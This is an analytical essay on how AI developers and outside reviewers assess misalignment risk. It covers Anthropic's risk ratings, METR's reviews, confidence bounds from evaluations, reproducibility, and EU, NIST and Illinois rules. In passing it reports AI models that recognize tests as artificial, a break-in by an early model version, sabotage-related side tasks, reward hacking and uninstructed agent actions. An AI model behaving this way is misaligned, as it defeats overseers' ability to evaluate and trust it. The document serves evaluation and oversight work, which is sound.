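In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The individual claims still pointed to a very low risk from the three kinds of misalignment, but Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become more uncertain.

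This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about an argument. An estimate of one in a million is worth little if there is a one in 100 chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but notes that Anthropic could hardly have chosen a lower one. Another of Anthropic's claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as merely low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source.

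The incidents were also evidence about $d$. In September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and that building evaluations representative of behavior in use was an open research problem. The incidents were less severe than the catastrophes in the Risk Report, so they do not refute its main claims, but they make a clean assessment weaker evidence that a model is sound.

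### What the outside reviewers could see

METR, an independent evaluation group, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whose risk Anthropic called "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. Its most detailed review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6.

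In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the risk that models automate AI research.

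| METR's review | Evidence METR had | Terms on redaction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, an internal review in draft, answers to over two dozen questions | METR assessed each of the five redactions in Anthropic's report | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Risk low; methodology questioned |
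| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether findings depended on it | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The October reviewers had less to work with than METR had in March. Jurkovic and colleagues say so at the top of their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", and explain that the engagement began before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. A reader who saw only that METR agreed both times might wrongly give the two verdicts equal weight.

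They also report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but changed no conclusions. The statement helps, but it cannot fully make up for the veto, because readers would never see a vetoed review. The November terms are better in this respect, because readers can allow for missing material if they know that the company removed something and whether the findings depended on it.

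In March, METR found the five redactions largely justified, based on their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The evidence that Anthropic supplied privately was a less visible problem. It led METR to withdraw or downgrade some objections, but it was not in the report, so other readers could not check those decisions. In one case, Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on hidden side tasks had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

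### What METR disputed

METR rated the reasoning behind each claim separately from its agreement with the claim. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in March, for example, but found significant issues in the analysis. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the February Risk Report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

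The main dispute in March was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is $d$ in the formula above. Anthropic argued that it generates many new scenarios for each run, so a model cannot have learned them in advance. METR replied that models can probably still recognize them as artificial. METR also knew of mildly misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. A second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

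METR acknowledged that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. There may indeed have been no major incident in public use, but Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the model, so the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Three conclusions from the same test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an email assistant discloses confidential information to people who should not have it. The evaluator draws 2,000 tasks at random from recent use and runs each once, and the judge flags none of the outputs. The assistant handles 40,000 such tasks a day. (All these numbers are invented.)

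The evaluator cannot conclude from this test that the model is safe, although it may be. An assistant that leaks something in one task out of 1,000 would pass about one time in seven, then cause 40 leaks a day. "Safe" also covers attacks and kinds of harm that the test did not examine. An unjustified claim of safety is dangerous because a customer would find a justified one very useful.

Anthropic came close to this kind of claim in April 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Because detection was only probable, this argument supports a low probability of such a propensity but not its absence, so the August wording, "very unlikely", is more defensible.

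A more cautious evaluator might write that no misbehavior was observed. That is true if the judge missed nothing, but it would be equally true after ten runs, or with a judge that never flags anything. The statement gives readers no basis for a decision, and no later discovery can prove it wrong.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 claimed that its tests "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and METR agreed with no significant reservations. The assessment also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from it, but METR was uncertain about this. The second claim is needed to draw a conclusion about the model from the test results, so a report with only the first claim would have left out the difficult part of the assessment.

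The evaluator could instead write that the assistant discloses confidential information in at most about 0.2 percent of tasks like those sampled, with 95 percent confidence. This is true if the sampling was random and the judge is as accurate as the evaluator thinks. A company that could not tolerate 80 leaks a day would know from this claim that it needs a larger test or a separate check on outgoing mail.

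### A conclusion that states its limits

A full version of the bounded claim might look like this:

> This example is invented. The testers examined build 4.1 of the email assistant with the standing instructions, tools and temperature setting that customers receive. They drew 2,000 tasks at random from those that English-speaking business customers gave the previous build in February, and ran each once between March 5 and March 9. The judge flagged no disclosure of confidential information, and it had caught all 60 disclosures that the testers planted in similar transcripts. If the tasks and the planted disclosures resemble real ones, the assistant discloses confidential information in at most about 0.2 percent of tasks, with 95 percent confidence, which is up to 80 disclosures a day at 40,000 tasks a day. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 3 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent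 of real tasks. Leaving those runs out barely changes the bound, but the testers could not measure suspicions that the model did not write down. The test did not cover deliberate attacks, other languages, tasks longer than an hour or the new payment tool. The result expires on September 9, or earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change, or if more than a tenth of tasks fall outside the categories sampled.

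The bound here is slightly looser than $3/n$ because it accounts for uncertainty in both the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity. The testers split the permitted 5 percent error equally between the two. At 2.5 percent each, the rate of flagged failures is at most $3.69/2{,}000$, or 0.184 percent, and the judge's sensitivity is at least $0.025^{1/60}$, or 94 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives a bound of 0.196 percent on the failure rate. Excluding the 60 runs in which the model mentioned a test raises the bound to 0.202 percent.

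An evaluator can't write such a number for catastrophic misalignment, because nobody can sample the situations that would cause it in realistic proportions. The evaluator can still state a limited conclusion in words, such as that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely unless the model can hide it from the assessment. The evaluator could then give the evidence on whether the model can hide it and the number of planted misaligned models that the assessors caught. The evaluator should also say in advance which results would change the conclusion, because otherwise it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the assessment could have failed. METR complained in March that Anthropic had given no rough idea of how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave to suggest that it had dangerous goals.

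### When a result expires

A finding about a fixed version of a model, such as "build 4.1 passed in March", remains true. But it stops being a reliable guide to current use once the developer replaces the model, customers find new uses for it, or attackers learn new techniques.

A report's cutoff date limits the evidence its conclusions can rest on. Anthropic's pilot report (2025) reviewed the state of risk as of early summer 2025, largely using evidence up to August 20. The August 2026 report covers models as of July 15, so its coverage was a month old when it was published. Claude Opus 5 was released in between and needs its own assessment.

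Conditions are often better than dates for deciding whether a result still applies, because a model can change completely in a week or not at all in a year. Anthropic's pilot and Opus 4.6 reports both set out when their conclusions would apply to later models. METR proposed adding a condition to the Opus 4.6 report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that gives it more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. If another developer started doing so, part of the risk argument would fail even if the model hadn't changed. A small increase in version number also doesn't prove that an earlier result still applies. METR doubted that Opus 4.5's good behavior gave strong assurance about Opus 4.6, because the changes in scale and training might have been too large.

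A review also needs to specify which version of a report it covers. METR wrote separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 drafts of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) promised to publish an updated review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

### Disclaimers that inform the reader

These qualifications can serve the tester better than the reader. Armor disclaims liability for any decision anyone makes in reliance on its report, although clients presumably pay for a report so that they can rely on it. A post in the *Penetration Testing mailing list archives* advises testers to say that testing was limited and that weaknesses may remain, partly because a client who is later hacked could sue a tester for calling the system secure.

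The objection is right about general disclaimers. "No test can find every problem" is as true after a careless afternoon of testing as after a thorough month, so it does not help a reader tell the two apart. A specific exclusion is more helpful, because a customer who reads "The test did not cover the new payment tool" knows to leave that tool switched off or pay for another test. GuidePoint's comparison with an attacker of similar resources is useful if the client also knows how many hours the testers had.

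Anthropic's August report contains both types. Its warning that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes could appear in almost any developer's report. But Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Readers could see which evidence was missing, and Anthropic published its analysis of those transcripts in October.

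A limitation should also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes an objection and then reaches the same conclusion. The complaint is somewhat unfair, since the overall rating did rise to "low". But that rating combines all the doubts, so readers can't see how much each one contributed. In the invented example, the testers removed the runs in which the model suspected a test and recalculated the bound. When testers can't do such a calculation, they can at least name the claim that would fail if the limitation matters.

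## What official guidance already borrows from software testing

Several official documents now give testers guidance on how to evaluate AI systems and what to report. They borrow heavily from software testing, but most were written with accuracy and robustness in mind rather than dispositions.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't prove compliance. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may use other methods.

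The Code covers dispositions more fully than the other documents. An appendix lists ten model propensities as possible sources of risk, including lawlessness, harmful resistance to goal modification, and collusion with other models. Companies that sign the Code must describe their model's propensities to the EU's AI Office and supply a specification of how they intend the model to behave. The Office can then judge outputs against the specification, though such specifications leave many cases undecided.

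The clause on testing is looser. Signatories must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" seems to let a company test capabilities alone. But the methods must also suit the risk, and the Code attributes loss of control partly to misalignment, so a capability test would be weak evidence about that risk. The thresholds for acceptable risk must normally refer to capabilities but need not refer to propensities, so a company could find that its model lies about tools in 2 of 1,000 replies and have no threshold to compare that with.

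The Code is strongest on scope and residual risk. Companies must report how they ran and scored each evaluation, what access the testers had, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, although a word such as "moderate" is enough. For each relevant evaluation, they provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Random sampling makes it harder to show the regulator only flattering transcripts, but if 1 percent of outputs are bad, five samples will include no bad ones 95 percent of the time.

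The Code requires signatories to allow a safety margin for tests that fail to bring out what a model can do, though no clause states Dijkstra's principle. Signatories must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, similar to the audit that found calculator hacking. The Code doesn't set a number for how much testing is sufficient.

One exemption works better for capabilities than for dispositions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model's capability scores must be no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible or harmless increases. For propensities, the company only has to know of no difference likely to raise the risk materially and have no other reason to suspect one. It may well know of no difference because it never compared the two models' propensities.

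### Software-testing rules applied to AI

The most direct borrowing is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). It contains "requirements and guidance on the application of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series", ISO's software testing standards, to AI systems. Testers choose techniques based on the system's risks, and many of the techniques come from the older series. Estonia's standards catalogue links the document to no directive or regulation, so it mainly matters to organizations that choose to follow it or agree to in a contract. ISO's public summary mentions neither dispositions nor failure rates. The full text costs 159 Swiss francs, which makes it harder to check whether a test followed the specification as reported.

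Australia's guidance is free and more specific. Statement 26 of the Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard, *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems*, separates what government agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. Agencies must define how they decide whether a test has passed. This includes considering statistical techniques, because "a single test case run may not be sufficient to determine success or failure", as well as considering metamorphic testing, and comparing the system with a reference system when there is no complete specification. The word "considering" weakens the obligation, since an agency that thought about repeated runs and decided against them has arguably complied.

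Statement 26 lists coverage and adequacy under "should", with a warning that full coverage may not be viable. It doesn't mention dispositions, but agencies can use its methods to test them. For example, an agency with a chatbot for benefit claims could check whether the chatbot gives less accurate answers when claimants write angrily.

The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) covers accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness. Fairness is partly a disposition, since the EU Code lists discriminatory bias as a propensity. The paper is not binding, and the association states at the outset that it does not "set standards or requirements".

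The actuaries also recommend something close to an operational profile, in which test data represent the people the system will serve and subgroups are sampled in proportion. They recommend adding "tail-end" cases, where the system may give poor results. Both kinds of data are useful, but testers should report the results for each separately.

### Guidance written for language models

Guidance written specifically for language models mostly leaves out dispositions. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary use. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft focuses on measuring "model capabilities", although many of its practices also apply to other behavior. The draft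 covers statistical uncertainty and qualified claims, and treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The Princeton researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 leading models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They also asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database lower an accuracy score equally.

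In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. It puts propensity evaluations "out of scope", along with red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

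Several of the network's practices would still improve a propensity evaluation. Evaluators should acknowledge what they have excluded and check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. If they refine a test repeatedly, they should document each change and its effect on the results so that readers can judge whether the search for misbehavior has become circular.

The US guidance that comes closest to addressing dispositions covers incidents rather than tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed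 it.

An evaluator could use this definition as a test oracle. It doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so claiming that its targets were simulated would not excuse the agent. But judges may disagree about which policies were implicit, especially when an agent assumes it has permission.

The documents differ on the four norms as follows:

| Document | Tests cannot show absence | When testing is sufficient | Scope statement | Residual risk |
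|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) | Implied by safety margin and open-ended tests | No number | Required, with conditions that would undermine the result | Probability and severity, in numbers or words |
| AI 800-2 draft (NIST) | Worst-case testing is an emerging practice | Balance of cost and uncertainty | Evaluation details and qualified claims | Statistical uncertainty |
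| Network guidance (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Interpretation excluded | Power analysis suggested | Exclusions acknowledged | Interpretation excluded |
| Statement 26 (Digital Transformation Agency) | Full coverage may not be viable | Coverage and adequacy recommended | Assumptions and amount of real-world testing | Not covered |
| Actuarial paper (International Actuarial Association) | Tail-end cases recommended | Wide range of cases, no number | Objectives, environment and requirements | Not among the listed testing principles |

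### What "reproducible" would require

The EU Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. Its glossary, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this as the ability to "obtain consistent model evaluation results" using the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Suppose a developer finds that an email assistant disclosed confidential information in 12 of 1,000 independent runs, and an outside laboratory repeats the evaluation and finds 20.

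To keep the conditions the same, the laboratory needs the exact model version, standing instructions, temperature, tool results and judge version. If the judge is a commercial model that its provider has since withdrawn, nobody can fully repeat the evaluation, so the developer should save the outputs and have people label a sample of them. Publishing the scenarios would let anyone repeat the test, but future models might be trained on them. Under the Code, a developer can instead show reproducibility by releasing the materials securely to the AI Office.

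It is harder to judge whether 1.2 percent and 2.0 percent are "consistent". The difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.15), but the data are also compatible with the second rate being more than three times the first. A rule that accepted any non-significant difference would give testers a reason to run small tests, because almost any two results would pass with few enough runs.

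A better rule sets a margin in advance, such as half a percentage point, and requires evidence that the two rates differ by less than that. Suppose the true rate is 1.5 percent in both laboratories, and the evaluator accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly declaring agreement and wants an 80 percent chance of correctly declaring it. Each laboratory then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.015 \times 0.985}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}100$$

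runs. The Code sets no margin and doesn't specify whether the rate or the verdict has to be consistent. If the limit were 1.5 percent and the evaluators used a three-way verdict, both of the original results would be inconclusive. The verdict would be reproduced, although the second rate was two-thirds higher.

The definition also refers to the "same input data", which suggests reusing the scenarios. Reusing them checks the developer's software and calculations, but new scenarios of the same kind would better test the claim about the assistant. An evaluator also can't fully control whether the model suspects it is being tested, which is arguably one of the conditions.

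A result can also be reproducible and wrong, as Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were. The Code covers this separately under external validity, meaning that results can stand in for behavior outside the test. It suggests that developers might show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. This documentation is useful, but it doesn't show that the model behaves the same way in both environments.

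### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will require an outside auditor to check whether large AI developers keep their safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and annual audits begin a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models were trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Cooley, 2026).

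Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audits required by Illinois law as safety audits of frontier models, but the auditor doesn't have to measure a model's dispositions. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Carahsoft, a software reseller, says the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and redacted report within 30 days.

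The wording of test conclusions is therefore a legal matter. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to release a model only if tests show that the model will never sabotage safety research. No set of tests can show this, so an honest auditor could not confirm that the developer kept its promise. If the framework instead specifies an upper confidence bound on the rate of sabotage for a defined set of tasks, the auditor can recalculate that bound from the test records.

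Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so developers may worry more about a critical public audit. Developers also have a reason to make their frameworks vague, because a framework that requires little is easier to comply with.

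### Whether to standardize now

One argument for standardizing now is that it sets a minimum for testing. Without any rule, a developer can run ten easy tests and claim to have tested its model for deception. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, regards the EU chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may influence expectations worldwide. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from civil rights and civil society groups, makes a related point, commending NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

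Auditors also need agreed standards to check against. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the Illinois timetable leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

The opposing argument is that standards could make immature methods permanent. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts AI models and datasets, praised NIST for avoiding "prescriptive methods in a rapidly evolving field". NIST's own list of open questions includes how evaluators can ensure that their measurements are reliable and valid. If regulators had required neuron coverage when it was new, companies might still be reporting a number that is weak evidence of whether a model misbehaves.

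The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, which is a reasonable way to measure consistency. If a standard also called for five runs when testing dispositions, testers would miss most rare misbehavior.

Standards also change slowly. The EU chapter's chairs suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. On that schedule, the Code published in July 2025 would not reflect OpenAI's simulated deployments or the 2026 cybersecurity incidents until mid-2027.

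One alternative is to standardize the process of designing a test rather than the test itself. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that helps organizations build evaluations around their own objectives. Corporate Compliance Insights supports this approach because a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". But custom tests are hard to compare, and a developer that designs its own can choose one it expects to pass.

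Outsiders also have to be able to read a standard to check whether anyone meets it. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

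The two sides disagree less when reporting rules are considered separately from testing methods. A requirement to publish the model version, the number of runs and the judge's error rate will probably still make sense in five years, whichever tests turn out to be best, but a requirement to use a specific test may not. The EU Code partly avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the standard rises as methods improve. But a company and its regulator can disagree about what counts as state of the art, particularly for dispositions, where the best methods are often only a few months old.
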